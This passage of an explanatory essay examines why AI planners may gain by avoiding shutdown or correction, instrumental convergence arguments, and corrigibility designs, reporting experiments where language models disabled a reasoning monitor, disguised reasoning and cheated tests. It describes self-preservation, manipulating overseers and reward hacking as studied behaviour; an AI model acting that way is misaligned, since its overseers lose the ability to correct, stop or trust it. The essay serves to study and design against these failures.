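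Pessimism under uncertainty means lowering the score of any option that the scorer is likely to misjudge. Huang and colleagues designed a version for language models, and its performance does not deteriorate as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider it too cautious because it penalizes every unusual answer equally. In their version, a second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers, and its error on a new answer is the penalty. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers.

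| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On two of the three sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so much of the improvement may come from avoiding a bad scorer. Preferring typical answers also fails by design when the right answer is unusual.

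People can also correct the objective as they go, as LeCun recommended in 2019. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular updates can guarantee steady improvement. Their proof requires people to know which attributes matter most at each moment and to act before the system has changed the world much. It also assumes that the system destroys nothing without gaining by it and does not hinder the updates. Without the assumption about needless destruction, the only strategy they can guarantee is to switch the system off immediately.

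### The same error in training and at inference

A developer can optimize against a faulty score while training a model or while running it. Gao and colleagues tested both, using reinforcement learning during training and best-of-n at inference time. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect. When they compared runs with equal proxy scores, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold reward before it declined. Aouad and colleagues found the same dependence on data for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that performance rises and then declines, as in reinforcement learning, even for training methods that have no separate reward model. On this evidence, the size of the error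 and the strength of the optimization matter more than when the optimization happens.

A policy that has learned to exploit an error will do so in every situation where it learned to, so developers have some chance of catching it in tests before release. A planner, however, starts a new search in every situation and may find an error that no test covered. A guardrail does immediately cover states its designers never thought of, as LeCun claims, but the learned parts of the cost and the world model are least reliable in those states.

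Errors in the cost or world model are easier to fix in a planner than in a trained policy. The planner's next search uses the corrected version, and engineers can also reduce the amount of search at any time. A policy trained on the faulty version behaves the same way until someone retrains it. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a policy trained on experience simulated by a world model can retain the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

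LeCun's 2022 paper proposes amortizing a planner for familiar tasks, which means training a policy to produce the planner's actions without the search. The policy would also learn the search's mistakes if nobody first checked the plans against real outcomes. Similarly, developers select for the same errors twice if they train a language model on a reward model's scores and then use that reward model to choose among its answers.

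## When a planner gains by avoiding shutdown

A planner with an accurate world model can still choose a plan that its owners would reject, if the task goes better when nobody can stop it. The standard example is Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which disables a person who might switch it off. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell points out that disabling the person is part of the best plan however small the chance of a shutdown, even though nobody programmed the robot to have hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

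### The coffee calculation

Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 100 and an undelivered one is worth nothing. A person on the route has a 5% chance of switching the robot off before it arrives. If the robot leaves its switch alone, the plan is worth 95 on average. If it first disables the switch, at an effort worth 1, the coffee always arrives and the plan is worth 99. (A planner that minimizes costs makes the same choice, with the signs reversed.)

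Designers who foresee this can add a penalty of 10 for disabling the switch, which lowers that plan's value to 89. But the search also covers plans the designers never listed. A detour that keeps the robot out of the person's reach loses 2 points and is worth 98, so the planner chooses it. The designers could instead penalize any outcome in which people can no longer switch the robot off, which would cover both plans.

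| Plan | No penalty | Penalty on disabling the switch | Penalty on "can no longer be switched off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the switch | 99 | 89 | 89 |
| Take the detour | 98 | 98 | 88 |

The outcome penalty works only if the world model can predict, for every point on the route, whether a person who tried to stop the robot would succeed, even if nobody tries. Recordings in which people never reach for the switch would teach the model little about this.

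An outcome penalty also misses plans that leave the switch working but make people less likely to use it. Suppose telling the person that it will be back in a minute takes 0.5 off the value of the robot's plan but lowers the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 1%. That plan is worth 98.5, whether or not the statement is true. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system can gain from such plans even if its goal is human welfare. That goal rules out killing people, but not harmless ways of making them less likely to intervene.

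Clark argues that a system may gain from manipulating people even when it harms them, because usually only a few people control the off switch. Suppose an objective adds up the welfare of 1,000 people, and ten of them can shut the system down. If manipulating those ten eliminated their entire share, the total would fall by 1%. If a shutdown would otherwise reduce the total by 5% on average, manipulating them produces a higher total. This assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, that the harm stays with the ten, and that the objective assigns no value to correcting the system.

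In general, the gain from a plan that avoids shutdown is

```
gain  =  p × V  −  c  −  penalty
```

where p is the reduction in the chance of shutdown, V is the value of finishing the task, and c is the effort. In the example, disabling the switch gains 5 − 1 = 4, so any penalty above 4 prevents it. But p is not always 5%. When a person is certain to press the switch unless the robot stops them, p is 100%. Leaving the switch alone is then worth nothing, while disabling it is worth 89 even after the penalty. A penalty of 10 therefore works while a shutdown is unlikely and fails when somebody actually tries to stop the robot. To work in both cases, it has to exceed 99, which is nearly the full value of the task.

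### The conditions behind the incentive

A planner gains by avoiding shutdown only if four conditions hold:

1. Its world model represents shutdown. The model must predict that somebody may switch the robot off and that the coffee will then not arrive.
2. Its planning horizon reaches past the shutdown to the loss that follows. A robot that looks ten seconds ahead has no reason to avoid a person it will meet in a minute.
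3. It can affect the chance of shutdown. A switch in a locked room gives the planner nothing to do, unless it can influence the person who has the key.
4. The cost of avoiding shutdown, including any penalty, is smaller than the gain.

The planners that LeCun's colleagues have tested on robots show little sign of meeting the first three conditions. When V-JEPA 2 controlled a robot arm, a switch on the far wall would have been beyond the arm's reach and the planner's horizon. But LeCun's research programme aims to remove these limits. If it succeeds, safety will depend mainly on the fourth condition, which designers control through the cost function.

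The critic in LeCun's 2022 design complicates the second condition, because its cost forecasts could lead even a planner with a short horizon to avoid a distant shutdown. However, the critic learns from recorded costs, and a robot records none while it is off. Whether the critic learns to predict a high cost for shutdown depends on what engineers enter for the missing period. If they enter the cost of the unfinished task, that choice creates an incentive to avoid shutdown.

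### LeCun's replies

The calculation partly supports LeCun's reply that the motive ends once the coffee is delivered. After delivery, disabling the switch gains nothing and still incurs a penalty of 1, so the planner doesn't do it. But if the robot disabled its switch on the way, the switch stays disabled after delivery.

The planner may also have a reason to avoid shutdown after it delivers the cup. If its world model assigns a 3% chance to the cup being on the wrong desk, staying on to check could be worth up to 3, which is more than the effort of disabling the switch.

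An agent meant to shut itself off can learn an objective that gives it a reason to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers such an agent, which treats steps that are useful for shutting down as rewarding in themselves. It may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting small proxy rewards. The same confusion could arise in a planner that adds a critic's forecast to the cost of every state it passes through.

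LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, citing the fact that non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate. But orangutans do avoid being killed, which is the closer comparison to avoiding shutdown. In a planner, the strength of a subgoal varies with how much of the main goal depends on it. Avoiding a 5% chance of shutdown is worth 5% of the task's value, which a modest hardwired term can outweigh, but avoiding a shutdown that is otherwise certain is worth as much as the whole task.

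His most practical reply was that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent such behaviour, and he compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. In the coffee example, a simple term works if it penalizes the right outcome, the penalty exceeds the value of the task, and the world model can recognize the outcome. Designers would also have to cap the value of the task, as with the urgent delivery past the vase. The comparison with brakes better supports a power cut-off that the robot cannot influence, because a brake acts on the wheels whatever route the driver has planned. Such a cut-off removes the third condition instead of the fourth.

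Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor strategy because they might retaliate. He added that an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Retaliation raises c, the loss from carrying out the violent plan, and may well rule that plan out. It doesn't affect the detour or the reassuring remark, for which c is small. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid, so the force field would be a failure too.

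LeCun's last two safeguards are physically attacking the machine and building a second machine to stop it. Both make the first machine more likely to be stopped, so its planner gains more by guarding against shutdown. They make people safer only if the planner cannot foresee them or cannot counter them.

### From one robot to most goals

Russell's example concerns a single invented task. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper that Clark quotes at length, Stephen Omohundro extended the reasoning to almost any goal. His opening example is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety, all because these actions help it win.

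Omohundro lists six such drives: to improve itself, to be rational, to preserve its goals, to prevent counterfeit reward, to protect itself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The argument for preserving goals uses the same reasoning as the coffee calculation. If somebody might change the robot's task to fetching tea, a planner that scores the future by its present objective counts that change as a lost coffee. Omohundro says these drives will appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for the possibility that LeCun's guardrails could counteract them.

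In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea in its now usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals and acquiring resources.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the opposing view. They model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a list of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They then ask what the best policy does under most possible choices of those rewards.

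Suppose the agent must end up permanently switched off, in room A or in room B. These three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, being switched off is best in 1% of the orders.

The theorem generalizes this count to every way of reassigning any given set of rewards to the states. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time and could stay forever in states other than shutdown, at least as many reassignments favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

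Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

```
Power(s)  =  ((1 − γ) / γ)  ×  average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]
```

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent did not choose where to start. The discount rate γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed, and the formula averages over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can move immediately to the better of two states and stay there, and 9/10 if it can choose from nine. According to a second theorem, states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, but few real environments exactly meet the theorem's definition of "more options".

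These theorems assume a finite, fully observable world and an exactly optimal policy. They give every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although the paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify good rewards. It also gives an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered agents that learn a reward function from training and then meet an unfamiliar situation. Assuming that every reward function consistent with the training was equally likely, they concluded that many such agents would avoid shutdown.

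Turner later doubted that the training reward should be treated as the trained system's goal. That doubt matters for learned policies, but a planner of LeCun's kind does choose plans by the cost its designers wrote. However, an engineer cannot use a theorem about most possible rewards to predict what a planner with one known cost will do, and has to work through the planner's actual numbers, as in the coffee example.

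### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the counting method with an example called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers can solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor predictor of what an agent will do.

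The second conclusion seems right, and it weakens the theorem considerably. But it doesn't change the coffee calculation. No coffee arrives in any Dreamland state, so a planner that scores only coffee would avoid all of them equally.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If a person can either help an old lady across the road or rob her, adding the options of blackmail and murder does not make that person more likely to harm her. The number of bad objectives therefore matters only if training or design could easily have produced them.

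Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a similar problem with Krakovna and Kramar's assumption. Under that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino snake, because it has never encountered one. Trained networks generalize better than that, but not always correctly. The video game agent that ran past its coin had learned the wrong lesson from thousands of consistent examples.

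Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but few people try to become one, because the attempt takes time and may fail. Bostrom argues that agents will pursue something because it would be useful to have, but whether they do also depends on the effort and risk involved.

Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or several stages, three biases appear: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose a game offers one prize a day for five days, and taking a prize ends the game. The agent takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other four, which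 happens one time in five.

That third bias resembles a bias towards survival, but Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show how they differ. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can play. Playing carries a one-in-six risk of death, but an agent that survives gets to choose again. An agent that makes a plan and keeps to it is much more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

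In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. If one option lets an agent bring about everything a second option would and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as being switched off by doing nothing.

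Gallow's agent may care about how an outcome came about, so staying on and doing nothing can differ in value from being off. For a planner, the designers decide whether the two differ when they write the cost function. If the function depends only on whether the coffee arrives, an idle robot scores the same as one that has been shut down, and Tarsney's argument applies. If the function also includes a penalty for resisting shutdown, the score depends on how the outcome came about, and the argument no longer applies.

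Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on its goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one is certain to get what it wants under the first option, and gets it five times in six under the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it a third of the time under the first option and half the time under the second.

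Clark answers Gallow with an argument that does not rely on randomly chosen goals. If an agent treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it, a possible shutdown lowers the expected result, whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive. Whether the agent acts on the incentive depends on its size, and that size depends on numbers like those in the coffee example.

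Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it is to promote a goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Both raise real questions about rational agents in general, but an explicit planner's design settles them for that planner. Its program defines promoting a goal as lowering the predicted cost, and it scores future states with its current cost function, whether or not a rational agent should.

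A more practical objection is that a shutdown request carries information. Thorstad discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A penalty on tampering violates that assumption, so LeCun could accept the theorem and keep his guardrails.

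Thorstad adds that a person who asks a machine to stop usually has a reason. Suppose the coffee robot has a guardrail cost of 1,000 for injuring anyone, and its world model has learned that people reach for the switch when they see danger. When a hand moves towards the switch, the predicted chance of injury rises to 10%, which adds an expected cost of 100. Disabling the switch is now worth 100 − 1 − 100 = −1, while letting the person press it is worth 0, so the planner lets them. But this works only for harms that the guardrail cost already covers. If the person reaches for the switch because they saw a cat in danger, and no cost term covers cats, the request doesn't change the planner's calculation. Some designs also treat the request as evidence that the objective itself is wrong.

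### Acquiring resources

The same arithmetic applies to resources. Suppose the coffee robot's battery gives it a 90% chance of reaching the desk. Charging first subtracts 2 from the plan's value but raises the chance to 99%, so the value rises from 90 to 97. If another robot needs the charger and the objective includes no penalty for depriving it, the planner still takes the charger.

Having only one delivery to make limits this incentive, since a second battery could add at most 1. Gallow makes a similar point about an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible, because hoarding resources would only delay the milk. A goal of making as much money as possible has no such limit, because each gain can pay for the next.

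There is weaker formal support for the claim that planners gain by accumulating resources at the expense of other agents than for the claim that they gain by surviving. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to do this. Tarsney regards money, energy and computing power as likely to help with almost any goal, but admits that this is an idealization. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping that another suggested, they all have complete power over the order.

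How far an agent would go to avoid shutdown depends on what else it values and what it could gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but may also care somewhat about people in other countries, and so do not try to destroy every competitor. Tarsney thinks the incentive to seek power predicts behaviour best for a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

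Thorstad doubts that AI systems will care so little for people that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that goals could be badly wrong if developers had to write them as formal instructions, such as "cure cancer as fast as possible". But language models can interpret an instruction using everything else they have learned. GPT-4o refused when Thorstad asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. This is less reassuring for LeCun's planner, because its designers write the goal as a formal cost function.

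## Designs meant to keep a planner open to correction

LeCun proposes fixing a faulty cost function by adding a term to it once the fault appears. This works only if the planner does not block the change, which it evaluates using its existing cost function.

Suppose the coffee robot makes 20 deliveries a day and its cost function counts only delivery time. Patients complain about the noise, so engineers plan to add a noise term tonight. The robot will then drive more slowly and take 20 seconds longer over each delivery. Under the present cost function, which ignores noise, the change adds 400 seconds a day and brings no benefit. A plan that keeps the engineers out tonight therefore scores better than one that lets them in, as long as it delays deliveries by less than 400 seconds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that a system maximizing one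 objective will rate a switch to another poorly, even if it knows that its programmers intended the other one all along.

As with shutdown, a planner makes this calculation only if its model can represent the event and its horizon is long enough to include it. A world model trained on videos of corridors cannot represent an engineer editing a file. The basic planning loop also assumes that the robot will carry out the whole sequence of actions it has found, so its predictions never include a future in which a new cost function picks different actions. The incentive arises when the world model starts to predict the robot's later choices from its cost function, or when a critic learns from old records that costs rise after engineers visit.

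Some designs deliberately keep a planner from treating its own modification as something that happens in the world. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes methods that treat a modification as internal to the agent rather than as an event in its environment. Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that one such method works only if the agent's world model leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. A general-purpose assistant that reads its engineers' emails would model both.

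Designers could penalize the planner for blocking changes, but Soares and colleagues think it would still have an incentive to do so. It would search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition of manipulation missed. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer a system that has no reason to run such a search.

### Compensation for being stopped

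Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed making a system indifferent to the change. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that moves a system from one objective to another, which the system has no reason to press, block or remove. For shutdown, Soares and colleagues wrote the combined objective as

```
button not pressed:   N
button pressed:       S + E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]
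```

N is the ordinary objective and S is an objective that rewards shutting down. E is the average the system expects, given the action it is considering. If somebody presses the button, the system receives the score it would otherwise have expected. The added terms do not depend on what the system does after the press, so from then on it follows only S and shuts down.

In the coffee example, a delivery is worth 100 and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way.

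| Plan | Ordinary value | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 95 | 100 |
| Tell the person it will be back in a minute | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Disable the switch | 99 | 99 |
| Take the detour | 98 | 98 |

With compensation, the planner does best by leaving the switch alone, and the designers did not have to list the detour or the reassuring remark. The chance of a shutdown no longer affects the comparison, so the result holds even when the person is certain to press the switch. A penalty of 10 failed in that case.

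The amount of compensation has to be right. Soares and colleagues prove that a fixed reward for shutdown gives the system a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if the reward is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high. A system that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful so that people press it. Designers of a cost-minimizing planner could accidentally make the reward for shutdown too high by assigning a positive cost to every second of operation and no cost to being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent with equivalent rewards that shuts down as soon as it can.

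Even the exact formula can give the system a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose N gives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The system can also build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises E[N | not pressed] to 10. The system therefore builds the arm, because it then collects the score for heads even when the coin lands tails.

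Compensation also gives the system no reason to keep shutdown working in machines it builds. If it writes software for a fleet of diggers, it will not accept even a slight delay to make them stop when somebody presses the button, because compensation makes up for any loss under S. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that timing matters. If compensation is based on what the system would expect once it has already reached the button, the system may still gain by going round it.

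### Uncertainty about the objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, starts from a robot whose goal is to do what a person wants but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act without letting anyone interfere, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The person knows U, the action's true value, and stops the robot if U is negative. Being off is worth 0, so

```
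value of acting   =  average of U
value of waiting  =  average of max(U, 0)
```

Suppose the coffee robot assigns an 80% chance to its route being fine, which would make the delivery worth 100, and a 20% chance to scalding somebody, which would be worth −200. Acting is then worth 80 − 40 = 40. Waiting is worth 80, because the person would prevent the scalding. If the robot assigned a 100% chance to the route being fine, acting and waiting would both be worth 100, and the slightest delay would make acting the better choice.

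Waiting helps only if the person's judgement is fairly good. If they choose wrongly a third of the time, waiting is worth only 40 and has no advantage. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational. If the person sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that may not be enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and others that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist. For example, its sensors may show that the corridor is clear when the person, who cannot see round the corner, is about to stop it.

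This design can handle some faults that a guardrail misses. If a person reaches for the switch because a cat is in danger, the robot can treat the movement as evidence that its objective is missing something, even if that objective has no term for cats. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat what it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent that respects people's wishes may also care about the request itself, apart from any danger it signals.

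However, the robot can only learn objectives that its designers allowed for. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that maximizes people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist people who tried to stop it drugging them. It could learn about drugs from their displeasure, but not that satisfaction was the wrong target. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from people's amendments also has a reason to manipulate people into amendments that make it easier to score highly.

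Researchers call the general form of this design an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the human and the robot both know the starting probabilities of the possible goals, so somebody has to supply them. The calculations also grow quickly with the number of goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) made them manageable with a network that predicts rewards and human actions, and a tree search that plans with those predictions. It worked in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is good evidence that an explicit planner can act while uncertain about its goal, but the Minecraft task does not test whether the planner accepts shutdown.

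### Short horizons and approval of single steps

A planner that scores only its next action gains nothing from disabling a switch that somebody might press later, but it is bad at long tasks, as V-JEPA 2 was when it had only a photograph of the final result. *MONA* (2025) relies on people for the missing foresight. The system picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer would score moving the gripper away from the destination to fetch a cup highly, and disabling the switch low.

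In *MONA*, a plan's actual outcome never affects the reward for its earlier steps. If a strategy succeeds later for reasons the overseer did not see, it gets no reward for that success, which blocks brilliant strategies as well as harmful ones. *MONA* also acknowledges that long or consequential single steps are very hard to evaluate, and an overseer who misjudges one may approve something harmful.

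Hudson's design uses the system's own foresight. It gives the system the option of refusing any update at no cost, then scores each action as if the system had refused:

```
score  =  Q(action, refusing updates)  +  δ if the system accepts updates
```

Q is the long-run value under the original objective and δ is a small bonus. For the coffee robot, driving straight to the desk while refusing updates is worth 100, and disabling the switch first is worth 99. Under the new score, driving straight is worth 100 plus the bonus if the robot accepts updates, so it drives straight and accepts them. The system picks the highest score at each step and does not plan ahead to protect later scores. Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance before an update arrives, and that no other correctable goal performs better.

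Hudson's proofs assume that updates come through designated channels. The design would not deter the system from blocking updates if it could do so without penalty, so engineers must attach at least a small penalty to every way of blocking them. Hudson also notes that the system could do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and that whoever controls the channels could use them for private ends.

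Hudson tested the design on small simulated agents. In the first test, an agent had to cross tiles that might trigger a shutdown. It was meant to accept signals from the designated channel and disable only the others. Agents trained with the new score usually did this, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In a second test, where agents picked fruit, giving a large reward for each update worked about as well, but those agents sometimes ignored ripe fruit to seek updates.

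Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Goal in the prompt | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 73.4% | 17.3% | 87.0% |
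| Hudson's version of that goal | 1.0% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

The models kept cheating but stopped avoiding the consequences, as intended. But the goal was only an instruction in a prompt, so the experiment partly measured how well the models follow instructions. It cannot show that a model trained on ordinary rewards would acquire such a goal.

### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, no matter how good either becomes. Thornley compares this to somebody choosing ice cream who has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

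In practice an agent rarely knows how long it will run. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for that case. The agent picks plan X over plan Y if

```
u_1(X_1) + u_2(X_2) + ...   >   u_1(Y_1) + u_2(Y_2) + ...
```

where X_1 is what plan X leads to if shutdown comes at the first possible time, X_2 if it comes at the second, and so on. The functions u_1, u_2 and so on measure how good each result is. The probabilities of the different times do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

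Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping later with 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip's worth of effort and swaps the probabilities, leaving a 10% chance of 0 paperclips and a 90% chance of 2. An ordinary maximizer resists, because that yields 1.8 paperclips on average instead of 1.2. Thornley's rule adds the outcomes for stopping early and stopping later without weighting them by these probabilities. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows shutdown. The same rule still lets it invest. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first leaves the agent with $1 whenever it stops, which scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the second scores 0 +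 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

Hudson objects that, because the agent ignores probabilities, it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. A robot that is almost sure to be off in a minute would still plan for the whole afternoon. Thorstad questions how useful the agent would be. People may well want an agent to press a button that gives it more time and a thousand more coins, but this agent would press it only about half the time. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, it would also never spend anything on charging.

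Thornley admits that such an agent might also prevent its own shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory over the shutdown button because that is the best site. The proposal also does not guarantee that new agents that the agent creates will accept shutdown, though exact copies would.

To train these preferences, researchers lower an agent's reward each time it repeats an earlier choice of run length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on very simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks that collect coins on a grid and to language models. The coin collectors varied their run lengths as intended. In new grids, they also collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available within their chosen run length than ordinary agents did.

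In October 2026 the team reported that the order of the options had partly caused its earlier language-model results, and reran the experiments. The new version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, each trained on 2,048 prompts. In one of the main test's 500 questions, a model writing a legal brief could spend effort on a script that made an early shutdown less likely. Doing so lowered the brief's score from 3 to 1 after an early shutdown and from 9 to 7 after a late one, but raised the average from 5.1 to 5.5 because a late shutdown became more likely. Thornley's rule forbids this trade. The table gives the share of answers that accepted such trades.

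| Model | Ordinary training | Thornley's training | Small gain: ordinary training | Small gain: Thornley's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model toward the intended behavior, and not just by making its answers more random. When influencing shutdown improved the work and had no downside, the models still chose it in at least 95% of answers. But in the main test they broke the rule in at least two thirds of answers. The models also only made written choices about imaginary shutdowns.

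### What an explicit planner makes easier

LeCun's architecture has an advantage here because engineers could write Thornley's sum into the program that scores plans. Training moved the language models of Cullen and colleagues only part of the way towards Thornley's rule. In LeCun's design, the world model would predict each plan's result for each possible shutdown time, and the program would add up the values of those results. If the predictions were correct, the planner would refuse the legal-brief offer every time.

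Compensation can also be built directly into a planner. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the button is pressed, a compensated system acts exactly as if it believed nobody would press it. Engineers can get that behaviour by having the planner simulate each plan with the press left out. This might even fix the fault with the coin, which Soares and colleagues suggest could be removed by reasoning about what would happen without a press instead of averaging over the cases in which none occurs. The arm would still press the button after tails, but the simulation would ignore the press and the coin would still show tails, so the planner would gain nothing by building the arm. It would still be indifferent to whether new machines can be shut down.

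The planning horizon is also a number in the program, but a short horizon restricts the planner only if engineers remove the critic, because the critic makes the planner account for consequences beyond the horizon. Hudson's score needs a long-run forecast, which a planner can get by simulating a future without updates. A trained network gets this forecast from a learned critic and must also learn the goal. Hudson thinks the training would probably produce correctable behaviour, but makes no firm claim about what happens inside the network.

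Uncertainty about goals and approval of single steps are harder to build into a planner. *AssistanceZero* shows that a planner can search while considering many possible goals, but its estimate of the value of waiting depends on a model of when and why people switch it off, which engineers would have to train on human behaviour. Approval of single steps needs either a person to rate every action or a network trained to imitate that person, and a strong search can exploit the network's errors.

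Designers could also rank the objectives strictly, as in a proposal by Nayebi that *The Oversight Game* mentions. A planner would compare plans first by how well they preserve people's control and use task performance only to break ties. Designers then wouldn't have to choose the size of a penalty. But Soares and colleagues point out that a system that put preserving shutdown above everything else might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

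A planner follows a flawed rule as exactly as a good one, and all these scores depend on a learned model's forecasts of what people will do. Hudson and Cullen's team experimented on trained agents and language models, so they did not test whether a planner with one of these rules would stay correctable. The design in LeCun's 2022 paper hard-wires the intrinsic cost so that the system's own learning cannot alter it, but a planner could still keep out engineers who want to change it. His architecture has a place for a rule about accepting correction, but engineers still have to choose the rule and write it.

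## What an overseer can inspect in explicit search and in a learned policy

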